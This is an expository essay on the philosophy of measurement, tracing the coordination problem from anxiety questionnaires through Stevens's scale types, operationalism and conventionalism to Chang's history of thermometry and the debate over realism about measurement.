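# The coordination problem in measurement: how we know what a test measures, and whether psychological attributes are quantities

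## Why it is hard to know what a test measures

In the philosophy of science, the coordination problem is the question of how to know that an instrument's readings correspond to the property its users want to measure. Physicists faced it with length, time and temperature. Psychologists face it when they ask whether an anxiety questionnaire measures anxiety, which they call the question of validity. The problem is hard in both fields because the obvious way to check an instrument requires knowledge that only a trustworthy instrument could supply.

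The maker of a mercury thermometer marks the height of the mercury in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. The mark at 50 stands for a temperature halfway between those of melting ice and boiling water if mercury expands by the same amount for every equal rise in temperature. An experimenter could test that by heating mercury in equal steps of temperature and recording its volume at each step, but to know that the steps were equal she would need a thermometer she already trusted.

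A psychologist might write an anxiety questionnaire with ten statements, such as "I often feel tense", and ask people to mark each one from 0 for never to 3 for nearly always, so that totals run from 0 to 30. She wants to know whether people with higher totals have more anxiety, and whether the difference in anxiety between totals of 10 and 15 is the same as between 20 and 25. She could answer both questions by comparing the totals with people's actual levels of anxiety, but nobody knows those levels. She could compare the totals with the results of a clinician's interview, but the interview is also an instrument, and someone would have to check it too.

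Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes the same circle for mass. To establish a theory of mass, physicists have to test its predictions, which requires a reliable way of measuring mass. But to show that a method is reliable, they need to know already how mass relates to force and motion. Van Fraassen (2008), in *The Problem of Coordination*, holds that nobody can answer what counts as a measurement of a quantity without answering what that quantity is, or the second question without the first.

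Another instrument can sometimes remove the circularity from a particular experiment. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands as it gets hotter, so using one to test whether things expand with heat seems to assume the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports a solution that Franklin and colleagues gave in 1989, which is to calibrate the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, whose working does not presuppose the law of thermal expansion. (To calibrate an instrument is to establish how its readings map onto values, usually against a reference.) This solves the problem for that experiment but leaves the gas thermometer unchecked. Using the gas thermometer to test whether the pressure of a gas rises evenly with temperature would be circular in the same way.

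### Readings, results and validity

An attribute is a property that things can have to different degrees, such as length, temperature or anxiety. A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, as some theory or definition describes it. The distinction matters in psychology because psychologists describe the same attribute in different ways. If one describes anxiety as a habit of worrying and another includes a racing heart and poor sleep, they will write different questions.

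Philosophers of measurement also distinguish indications from measurement outcomes. An indication is an instrument's raw reading, such as a mercury height or a set of ticked boxes. A measurement outcome is a claim about the measured thing that someone infers from the indication, for example that an object has a mass of 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%. The inference always needs assumptions. A ten-metre steel tape that is 20 degrees warmer than when its maker marked it has stretched by about 2.4 millimetres, so a surveyor who copies down the number gets a length slightly too short. To correct it, she needs a law of thermal expansion and the tape's temperature. She can therefore infer two different outcomes from the same indication, depending on whether she treats the tape as rigid or as expanding. A total of 18 on the anxiety questionnaire is also an indication, and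 "this person is moderately anxious" follows from it only if the person understood the statements, answered them honestly, and means by "often" roughly what other people mean.

Coordination means linking indications to the attribute. It covers both whether the indications vary with the attribute and how they do, such as whether equal differences in the indications correspond to equal differences in the attribute.

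Reliability is the consistency of a test's results across items, occasions or raters. Validity, in its ordinary sense, is whether a test measures what its makers intend it to measure, though theorists dispute the exact definition. A test can be highly reliable and not valid at all. Suppose a school assesses intelligence by measuring the circumference of each pupil's head, and two teachers get the same figure to the millimetre, both now and a month later. Hardly any examination is as reliable, but the result is worthless as a measure of intelligence. A mathematics test made of long word problems is more likely to mislead people if the children taking it are still learning the language. Each child's score may barely change from one version of the test to the next, while the ranking mostly reflects how well the children read.

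Reliability is easier to establish than validity because a researcher only has to compare indications with other indications, without knowing any value of the attribute. Validity concerns the relation between indications and the attribute, which is where the circle arises. Physicists face a similar gap. Repeated weighings may cluster tightly because one bias affects them all, and in that case their agreement does not show that they are accurate. In psychology, researchers often fit a statistical model to people's answers, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of measurement points out, even a good fit with repeatable results does not determine what the questionnaire measures.

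### Stevens's four types of scale

The questionnaire raised a doubt about the sizes of steps as well as about anxiety, and psychologists usually discuss that doubt in terms that come from a dispute over loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. One of them held that a law relating the intensity of sensations to the intensity of stimuli is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations together would mean. The committee had used a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens and a co-author as its test case, and Stevens replied that the members really disagreed about the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined it broadly as "the assignment of numerals to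 objects or events according to rules". Different rules produce different types of scale, and the types differ in how far someone can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class a thing belongs to | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Numbers of football players |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any order-preserving rescaling | Mohs hardness of minerals |
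| Interval | Equality of differences as well | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Equality of ratios as well | x′ = ax, with a positive | Temperature in kelvin, length |

An order-preserving rescaling changes numbers in a way that keeps their order but may alter the sizes of the gaps. The Mohs scale of hardness, which runs from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond, allows any such change, so comparisons of averages on it are unreliable. If one tray holds a piece of talc and a diamond, and another holds two pieces of apatite, hardness 5, the first tray has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. Replacing every number with its square root keeps all the minerals in order, but now the apatite has the higher average, about 2.24 against 2.08. The minerals have not changed, so which tray has the higher average depends on the choice of numbers. Comparisons of medians are more reliable,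 because the middle item stays in the middle under any change that preserves order.

Celsius temperatures allow meaningful comparisons of differences. The gap between 30 and 60 °C is three times the gap between 20 and 30 °C, and it is still three times as large in Fahrenheit, 54 degrees against 18. Ratios of the temperatures themselves change with the scale. The ratio of 60 °C to 30 °C is 2, but the same two temperatures have a ratio of about 1.6 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and about 1.1 in kelvin (333 to 303). We can't call 60 °C twice as hot as 30 °C because the zero of the Celsius scale was chosen for convenience. The kelvin scale has an absolute zero, and Stevens thought it probably did allow people to say that one temperature is double another.

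Stevens conceded that, by this classification, most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal, and that strictly they ought not to compute means and standard deviations from them. He did not want to forbid the practice, writing that it often led to fruitful results and that the results are wrong only to the extent that the steps are unequal. But the psychologist with her anxiety totals does not know even roughly how unequal the steps are, so she cannot tell how large her error is. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson objected, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, that people who use the typology to design statistical software ignore decades of progress in data analysis.

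Stevens's definition is very broad. As he admitted, even numbering football players satisfies it, and the psychologist Joel Michell has argued that it allowed psychologists to skip the question of whether the attributes they study are quantities at all. It also doesn't solve the coordination problem. The table shows which conclusions are valid once the type of scale is known, but not how to find out the type. On Stevens's account, people mark off equal intervals of temperature "by noting equal volumes of expansion". That works only if equal expansions go with equal rises in temperature, which the owner of the mercury thermometer could not check.

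### Defining a quantity by its procedure

At Harvard, the physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise a succession of new ones, with no established gauge to check them against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects his philosophy to this predicament and to the shock of Einstein's discovery that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the observer.

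Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, escaped the circle by identifying a quantity with the procedure for measuring it. He argued that we know what length means once we can tell the length of any object. To do that, we lay a rod along the object, mark where the rod ends, move it to the mark and count how many times it fits. In his words, "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism. If he is right, the rod procedure measures length by definition, and nobody needs independent access to length to confirm it. This view appealed to psychologists. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, and Stevens became one of the most energetic promoters of operational definitions in psychology.

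Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that different ways of measuring length define different concepts. Surveyors measure large plots of land by sighting along beams of light from the ends of a base line and computing distances from the angles. Strictly, he held, this measures "optical" length, whereas laying down rods measures "tactual" length. The practical justification for calling both "length" was that experimenters had not yet found a numerical difference between the results. On this view, saying that a star is 100,000 light years away is a different kind of statement from saying that a goal post is 100 metres away.

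Bridgman found this circularity again at the smallest scale. Physicists had calculated a diameter for the electron from equations in the theory of electricity. To verify those equations at that scale, they would have to measure lengths there, which they could do only by using the equations. Bridgman called this a vicious circle and concluded that at that scale length merges with other concepts and is no longer an independent concept.

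The trouble with operationalism is that if a procedure defines the attribute, the procedure cannot be wrong, and, as the philosopher Donald Gillies stressed, there is no longer any point in asking whether it is valid. Suppose two anxiety questionnaires rank the same people differently. A strict operationalist has to say that each perfectly measures its own attribute, anxiety-1 or anxiety-2, and that a patient who complains that the questionnaire missed how anxious she is has misunderstood the word. But a psychologist who worries about validity wants to take that complaint seriously.

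The philosopher of science Carl Hempel objected that if every procedure brings its own concept, there will be endless lengths and temperatures, and scientists will lose the simple network of laws they are trying to build. He added that as laws accumulate, scientists often have good reason to revise their original procedures, which they could hardly do if those procedures fixed what their terms mean. Bridgman would reply that scientists must show that two procedures measure the same thing rather than assume it, and he has more of a case here than his critics allowed. Two questionnaires do not measure the same attribute merely because both have "anxiety" in the title. But requiring evidence that different procedures measure the same thing is much weaker than claiming that they never do.

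Bridgman also never settled what counts as an operation. He first meant physical manipulations, then included calculations on paper and mental acts such as counting. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that the doctrine is trivial if any symbolic or mental act counts, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures do. This was a particular difficulty for psychologists, whose operations consist largely of giving people instructions and recording what they say. By 1938 Bridgman had conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Later psychologists kept operational definitions only as provisional statements of which evidence they would count as a sign of the attribute.

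### Settling the matter by convention

A generation earlier, the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach had responded to the problem differently. Liquids expand at different rates when heated, and the ratio between their rates changes with temperature, so thermometers filled with different liquids can agree at 0 and 100 degrees but disagree in between. Mach, in *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, thought that the question of which liquid expands uniformly had no answer. On finding that two careful French experimenters, Dulong and Petit, had remarked on how far glass departs from uniform expansion, he asked in astonishment by what criterion they could tell. "Uniform" means equal expansion for equal rises in temperature, and nothing determines which rises are equal until people choose a standard substance. Mach counted three conventions in this choice: using volume as the sign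 of temperature, picking a substance, and picking a rule that assigns numbers to volumes.

The rule for assigning numbers can affect what people believe about the thing measured, as Mach showed with a temperature scale proposed by the chemist John Dalton. On the familiar gas scale, temperature rises by equal amounts when the pressure of a gas at constant volume rises by equal amounts. On Dalton's, temperature rises by ten degrees each time the pressure grows by a factor of 1.0179. If the pressure is halved repeatedly, starting at the melting point of ice, the gas scale falls to about −137 °C, then to about −205 °C, and approaches −273 °C without passing it. Dalton's scale drops by about 391 degrees at every halving, without limit. Anyone brought up on the gas scale will feel that there must be a lowest possible temperature, a thought that might never occur to someone brought up on Dalton's.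 Mach concluded that people should not mistake properties of their symbols for properties of the things symbolized. In Stevens's later terms, the two scales are order-preserving rescalings of each other, so the order of hot and cold gives no reason to prefer either.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, developed this view most fully for length. In *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (1958; German original 1927), he imagined a huge sheet of glass with a hemispherical hump in the middle, lying above a flat, opaque plane. Light from straight overhead casts the shadow of everything on the glass onto the plane. People who live on the glass can discover the hump with measuring rods, because distances near the middle do not fit the geometry of a flat surface. If people also live on the plane, and some force changes the size of everything there, including their rods and bodies, to match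 the shadows from above, their measurements will agree exactly with those of the people on the glass. They will conclude that they also live on a surface with a hump.

They could detect the force if it were heat, because copper and wooden rods expand by different amounts and would yield different geometries. But a force that acts on all materials alike and that no wall can block, which Reichenbach called a universal force, would leave no such difference. Because such a force is possible, no measurement can settle whether two distances in different places are equal until someone has defined what equality means for them. Reichenbach called a definition of this kind a coordinative definition. One example is the rule that a measuring rod keeps its length when someone moves it. This rule is a decision about how to apply the concept of length, so it is neither true nor false. Once people have adopted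 it, other statements about length can be true or false relative to it.

This improves on Bridgman's account in two ways. First, the circle starts from a decision, which needs no evidence because it is not a claim. Second, the rule is not the whole meaning of "length", so several procedures can measure the same attribute and some of them can be mistaken.

Adopting a convention does not show that it is a good one. Suppose a psychologist stipulates that equal differences in questionnaire totals are equal differences in anxiety. Therapy then takes severely anxious patients from 28 to 20 and mildly anxious patients from 12 to 6. By her rule, the severely anxious patients improved more, by 8 points against 6. A colleague who uses the square roots of the totals finds that the mildly anxious patients improved more, by about 1.0 against 0.8. If the choice of rule is arbitrary, the finding about who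 benefits most from therapy is arbitrary too.

Physicists did not choose so freely, and Tal criticizes the conventionalists for treating physicists' choices as mere conveniences that simplify the laws of physics. He also finds their account too static, because they saw the replacement of one standard by another as sudden and arbitrary, whereas real standards tend to improve gradually. The designers of Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic timescale by which the world sets its clocks, took care to keep it compatible with the older astronomical timescales while greatly reducing the uncertainty.

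The charge of neglecting experiment fits some conventionalists better than others. Mach wanted a temperature scale that is "universally comparable" and that people can construct accurately, and only experiments can show whether a thermometer meets these requirements. Reichenbach held that only the initial coordinations are arbitrary, and that the coordinations physicists build on them can be tested. *A Filosofia do Espaço de Hans Reichenbach* (Pamplona and Bessada, 2026) defends him on this ground against readers who take him for a plain conventionalist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach (1891—1953)* also credits him with the view that observation bears on physics, geometry and coordinating definitions taken together.

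Still, neither of them explained how experiments could guide the initial choice, as they did for temperature. When physicists in the mid-nineteenth century chose the expansion of air as their standard, they relied on detailed comparisons of how consistent the readings were for thermometers with different fillings. An experimenter can check whether two air thermometers agree without knowing the true temperature of anything.

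## How thermometers came to measure temperature

Scientists solved the coordination problem for temperature, though it took more than two centuries. In the early seventeenth century, people could feel that one thing was warmer than another and had just begun to make instruments that responded to warmth. By the late nineteenth century, physicists were correcting gas thermometers by hundredths of a degree to fit a scale that does not depend on any particular substance. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang recounts this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and much recent philosophy of measurement starts from his account.

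### From touch to fixed points

People first judged temperature by touch. The liquid in a glass tube usually rises when the air feels warmer, so they had a reason to treat its height as a sign of warmth. Such an instrument, called a thermoscope, puts things in order from cold to hot but does not show how much hotter one is than another. Its readings sometimes conflicted with touch. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, notes that caves feel warmer in winter than in summer but are actually warmer in summer. People trusted the thermoscope over touch because its results were more regular across occasions and observers. They came to use it to correct touch, even though they had first trusted it only because it mostly agreed with touch.

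The owner of a thermoscope could tell which of two rooms was warmer, but he could not compare his results with anyone else's. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture slides on Chang's book). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) shows a thermometer from 1754 with 18 scales. On one scale from the 1720s, 0 stood for the greatest heat and water froze at 65 degrees.

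To make results comparable, people needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. A thermoscope, which shows changes in temperature but has no numerical scale, is enough to test whether melting ice is always equally cold. If the liquid returns to the same mark whenever someone puts the bulb into melting ice, that is evidence that the temperature is the same each time. The test assumes only that the liquid stands at different heights at different temperatures.

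When the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference, but it also seemed to matter whether the water bubbled gently or violently. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc wanted to separate true boiling from the vapour that forms around escaping air bubbles, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that the airless water reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure and then boiled explosively.

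Purifying the water had made the fixed point less steady. Experimenters got steadier results from the steam above the water, at standard pressure and in a suitable vessel, with some air and dust left in the water. Chang concludes that people have to manufacture fixed points when nature does not supply good ones. Granados Mateo stresses that manufacturing the boiling point did not mean inventing it by convention. Many arrangements gave inconsistent readings, and experimenters had to find out which ones gave the same reading repeatedly.

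### Which liquid expands evenly

Fixed points settle where the marks for 0 and 100 go but, as Mach noted, thermometers filled with different liquids can still disagree in between. Chang gives these readings for three thermometers at the same temperatures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Experimenters could reject water as a thermometer fluid without knowing any temperatures. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so in that range a water thermometer falls while other thermometers rise, and its readings don't even put temperatures in the right order.

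Mercury and alcohol thermometers put things in the same order, so the order doesn't show which liquid expands evenly. If mercury expands evenly, then over four equal steps of temperature the alcohol thermometer rises by 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees, which means that alcohol expands faster as it gets hotter. If alcohol expands evenly, mercury expands more slowly as it gets hotter. Both descriptions fit every reading in the table, and adding readings from a third liquid would not settle which is right.

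Chang calls this form of the coordination problem the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. To infer a temperature, X, from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury, a scientist needs a law, X = f(Y). But to find f by experiment, she would already need values of X.

The most promising solution was to mix hot and cold water. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black was distinguishing a body's temperature from the amount of heat in it, two things people had confused. In *Heat*, Fenby (1987) associates this distinction with the beginning of the modern science of heat. Black also saw that different substances need different amounts of heat to warm by one degree, a property now called specific heat. In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, Sherry (2011) argues that Black's work made it possible to distinguish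 thermometers, which measure the size of temperature differences, from thermoscopes, which show only which temperature is higher.

A thermoscope can show only that the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water is somewhere between the two. But if no heat escapes, and warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, then the sizes of temperature differences affect what we should expect. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should end up at 50, and three parts of the cold water to one of the hot should end up at 25.

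De Luc used this reasoning in 1772 to compare thermometers filled with different liquids. On his scale, water boiled at 80 degrees. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc declared that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers.

De Luc's test was better than simply preferring mercury, because mercury could have done badly. But he had assumed that the specific heat of water is constant, and John Dalton believed it was not. Hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, and Dalton thought this reduced their capacity for heat, so that mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy had set out a rival theory in 1803, which implied that they were colder. Dalton wrote in 1808 that until someone settled the matter, it was "of little use" to mix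 water to find the true mean temperature. Settling it would require measuring how much heat water needs for each equal rise in temperature, which would itself require a thermometer that marks equal rises.

Others hoped to find the answer in a theory of gases. In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac both reported that all gases expand by the same fraction when they warm by the same amount, which suggested that gases respond to temperature and little else. But all gases could expand alike without expanding evenly. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to derive even expansion from the theory that heat is a material fluid, caloric. He argued that the pressure of a gas is proportional to ρ²c² and its temperature to ρc², where ρ is its density and c is the free caloric in each molecule. Pressure is then proportional to density times temperature, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas rises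 evenly with temperature. The conclusion was nearly right, but the argument depended on assumptions about caloric, which physicists later abandoned.

### Regnault's test of agreement

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked for less. He did not try to prove that any thermometer showed the true temperature. He argued that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, and he could check that without any theory of heat. NYU reproduces his results for mercury in two kinds of glass:

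| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The makers had filled these thermometers with the same liquid and marked them at the same fixed points, yet their readings differed by more than six degrees at high temperatures. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one containing air about three quarters as dense as the air in the other. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to 340 °C. But a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320 °C.

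Regnault's test assumes only that a real physical property cannot have two different values in the same situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 354 and 360.5, at least one of them is wrong. Since they differ only in their glass, using mercury does not guarantee a correct reading. Regnault could reach this conclusion with almost none of the contested assumptions about heat that De Luc had needed for his verdict.

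Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, but he still used them inside his air thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the connecting tubes. The error this could cause was limited because the tubes held little air and were not very hot. He also judged the whole apparatus by whether its final readings agreed, so a large enough error from the mercury would have shown up as disagreement.

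Regnault had found the most consistent thermometer, but he had not shown that air expands evenly. Two air thermometers that agree on the ordinary gas scale would also agree on Dalton's, because relabelling both in the same way cannot make them disagree. Regnault was also lucky to get a clear result. If alcohol thermometers had agreed with each other as well as air thermometers did, but disagreed with air thermometers, he could not have used his test to choose between alcohol and air.

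Agreement between different kinds of instrument helped where ordinary thermometers failed. To find the freezing point of mercury, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly until it freezes. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the same point with an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which converts a temperature difference into an electric current) and six alcohol thermometers. The thermocouple gave −40.5 °C, and according to NYU all six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The modern value is about −38.8 °C, so these readings were closer to each other than to the modern value.

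### Kelvin's absolute temperature

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on the behaviour of one substance, as the air scale did. His 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* described the air scale as strictly "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though good enough for practical purposes.

Thomson based his temperature scale on the theory of heat engines by the French engineer Sadi Carnot. An engine takes heat from something hot, releases heat to something cold, and does work. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam or on air. Thomson therefore defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which one unit of heat always yields the same amount of work. When a colleague calculated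 the new scale from Regnault's data, with 0 and 100 in their usual places, it read about 53 where the air thermometer read 50, and about 180 where the air thermometer read 200.

Thomson soon had to change the definition. Carnot had assumed that all the heat passes through the engine, as water passes through a waterwheel. James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine converts some of the heat into work. In 1854 Thomson proposed that two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heat a perfect engine takes in at one and gives out at the other:

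T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Suppose a perfect engine runs between boiling water and melting ice and gives out 273 units of heat for every 373 it takes in. The two temperatures are then in the ratio 373 to 273. If we also set the difference between them at 100 degrees, they must be 373 and 273, roughly their values in kelvin.

The two definitions produce scales with differently spaced degrees. On the 1854 scale, heat Q falling through a small temperature drop dT yields work JQ dT/T, where J converts units of heat into units of work. A one-degree drop therefore yields less work at high temperatures than at low ones. For every degree to yield the same work, as in 1848, the scale has to rise with the logarithm of T. Thomson's first scale is related to his second much as Dalton's is to the ordinary gas scale, and like Dalton's it has no lowest temperature. Thomson himself wrote that −273 on the air thermometer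 would correspond to infinite cold. So physicists still had to choose a scale, even with the theory of heat engines. Thomson called the relation behind the second definition more convenient, and the resulting scale also agreed very closely with the air thermometer.

Nobody could measure either kind of temperature directly, because a perfect engine would need frictionless pistons and perfect insulation. Thomson and Joule used gases instead. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly, so they needed to know how far real gases depart from the ideal. They forced gas through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but real gases usually cool a little, and they calculated a correction from the cooling. According to NYU, the correction was at most about 0.04 degrees between 0 and 100 °C and about 0.4 degrees at 300 °C. But they had measured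 the cooling with ordinary thermometers, which were the instruments they wanted to correct.

### Why the circle is not vicious

Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction. Chang describes a method for repeating the correction, which he credits to the physicist Hugh Callendar and the chemist Henri Le Chatelier. The method uses the law pv = (1 − φ)RT for a real gas, where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is a small term for the gas's departure from the ideal. A physicist first treats the air thermometer's readings as absolute temperatures and uses them to estimate φ from the cooling experiments. She then uses the law with this value of φ to correct the readings, and estimates φ again with the corrected readings.

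This works because an error in the first temperature has little effect on the result. Near the melting point of ice, at standard pressure, φ is only about 0.0012, and it varies as 1/T³. If the first temperature is wrong by 0.3 degrees, or about 0.1%, the estimate of φ is wrong by about 0.3% of its value, and the corrected temperature is wrong by only about a thousandth of a degree. Nothing guaranteed in advance that the corrections would shrink like this, so a physicist should check that they do for each gas.

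Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration, a process of "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one". Scientists accept an existing standard without proof, use it to make a better one, then use that to correct the first. Sometimes they add to the old standard, as when they put numbers on a thermoscope. At other times they overturn part of it, as when thermoscopes showed that we misjudge the temperature of caves by touch. Chang compares the second kind of progress to looking at his scratched glasses through the same glasses, which are good enough to let him see the scratches.

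A circular argument is vicious if it would give the same answer whatever the world was like. Suppose someone divides mercury's expansion into equal parts, calls each part an equal rise in temperature, and concludes that mercury expands evenly. The same argument would work for any liquid. Regnault also started from thermometers he could not justify, but his mercury thermometers could give conflicting readings, and they did. Callendar and Le Chatelier's corrections could have grown at each round. In both cases the experimenters assumed something about temperature and then tested it in a way that could show it was wrong.

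Van Fraassen held that nobody can say what temperature is independently of what measures it. As Tal sets out, he explains Regnault's result from two vantage points. From within the history, Regnault could not appeal to molecules or absolute temperature. He could see only that air thermometers agreed with one another better than the alternatives did, which was a good reason to prefer them. From above, using later theory, physicists can explain why they agreed. Air molecules at ordinary pressures are so far apart that they hardly affect one another, so changing the air's density makes little difference. Sulphur dioxide is much closer to condensing, so it behaves less like an ideal gas.

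Physicists used thermometers to test the theory, so the view from above could not justify the thermometers by itself. The view from within provides a weaker justification that does not depend on the theory. Van Fraassen holds that the process looks unjustified only to someone who demands a starting point with no assumptions. In *The Problem of Coordination*, he argues that Reichenbach did not have such a starting point either. To match mathematical quantities with physical things, Reichenbach first needed a way to identify the physical things, so he had to take something as given.

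### Were the values there to be found?

Philosophers who accept this history still disagree about what it shows. Realists about measurement think temperature had a quantitative structure before anyone built a thermometer, and that scientists discovered that structure. Anti-realists think the structure, or at least the values, came from fitting the concept to instruments. Chang writes that real values "only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", where operationalizing a concept means linking it to actual procedures.

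The main argument for anti-realism, the argument from coordination, is that no one can know whether a scale matches the structure of temperature. Knowing this would require comparing the two, but people have access to temperature only through thermometers and theories, so they can only compare one set of results with another. To do more, they would need what van Fraassen, in a passage Isaac quotes, calls an "impossible god-like view". The results also depend on choices, such as which scale to use. If physicists had kept Thomson's first scale, they would not say that the step from 100 to 200 °C is as large as the step from 0 to 100.

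Realists can accept this argument's claims about evidence and still reject its conclusion, because a structure we can't inspect directly may still exist. If several methods measure one attribute with a definite structure, we should expect their results to converge, and when they don't, we have a reason to think something has gone wrong. Realists therefore treat convergence as evidence of success. Anti-realists who define success as convergence have trouble explaining why some attempts converge and others don't, or why convergence matters.

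Realists can also accept that convention settles more than the unit. Imagine three baths at 273, 373 and 510 kelvin. A perfect engine running between the first two would convert about 27% of the heat it takes in into work, and so would one running between the second and third. Thomson's first scale represents these equal efficiencies as equal temperature differences, and his second represents them as equal temperature ratios. We can choose either scale, but the efficiencies are equal regardless. Their equality is a fact beyond the order of hot and cold, and every workable scale has to be consistent with it.

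This also helps realists answer van Fraassen's question, in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, about which quantities they suppose to be real. They would struggle to say whether nature contains T or the logarithm of T. They do better to say that both sets of numbers represent the same structure.

Isaac defends a more modest realism. He thinks successful measurements reveal fixed points, which are features of the world that stay the same when theories change. His best example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance. Jean Perrin found it from the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, and Robert Millikan from the charge of the electron. They used different models, and the jiggling that Perrin used as evidence was a source of noise for Millikan. Early estimates often agreed only to within a factor of ten or so, but by 2014 physicists knew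 the number to about nine significant figures. Isaac argues that no convention can produce such agreement. Once experimenters assign a number to the boiling point, two vessels that yield different numbers differ by a definite amount, which redefinition cannot remove.

I find this convincing for the points but less so for the distances between them, which Isaac also takes to be objective. Both of Thomson's scales have fixed points at melting ice and boiling water, and both allow ever more precise readings, but they space other temperatures differently. Physicists need the theory of heat, as well as precise and repeatable numbers, to say which features of the spacing belong to temperature.

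Critics also accuse realists of being out of date (the argument from obsolescence). Many realists want to reserve the word "measurement" for quantities, but social scientists talk usefully about measuring attributes they may only be able to rank, such as student satisfaction. One compromise is to call careful ranking "measurement" and keep "quantity" for attributes with more structure. Realists who dislike this compromise can reply that physicists reduced their errors from several degrees to hundredths of a degree, and that it is hard to say what a similar gain in precision would be for an attribute that has only an order.

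Realists should not demand proof that an attribute is a quantity before anyone tries to measure it, because the first thermometer makers could not have met that demand. They divided their tubes into equal degrees long before anyone had shown that equal degrees of temperature exist, a risk that two centuries of results justified. Realists can let people who study satisfaction take the same risk, as long as those researchers admit that their assumption could turn out to be false.

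### What thermometry had in its favour

Their chances depend partly on whether they have the advantages that thermometer makers had. Sherry thinks the history of temperature is a better guide than formal measurement theory to whether mental attributes are quantities. Tal doubts that researchers could stabilize well-being questionnaires in the same way.

Thermometer makers could control their materials. De Luc could take the air out of water, and Regnault could change the glass or the density of the air while keeping everything else the same. Anyone who doubted a reading could put the bulb back into melting ice and see whether the liquid returned to its mark. Psychologists have no similarly reliable way to return a person to the same state of anxiety.

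They also found instruments that agreed with each other, which care alone could not have guaranteed. If air thermometers filled at different densities had disagreed, as mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass did, Regnault would have had no standard to recommend.

Physicists eventually had a theory that connected temperature with heat and work, which they could measure in other ways. Without that theory, they would have had a very consistent air thermometer but no reason beyond convenience to say that its degrees marked equal differences in temperature.

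## Why a standardized instrument may still measure the wrong thing

Standardizing an instrument means fixing its procedures, references and norms so that it gives comparable results wherever people use it. This doesn't establish what the instrument measures, though many people assume that a test measures what its title says when schools and clinics describe it as standardized, as they often do. The workmen Halley complained about could have standardized their instruments by copying one another's marks, even if none of them knew what made the liquid rise.

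Standardizing an instrument is easy to confuse with coordinating and calibrating it. The maker of a spring scale coordinates stretch with weight by relying on the fact that the spring stretches in proportion to the load. She calibrates the scale by hanging known weights from it and marking where the pointer stops. If every maker uses copies of the same kilogram and follows the same instructions, their scales are also standardized, and a grocer and his customer will get the same result when they weigh the same goods.

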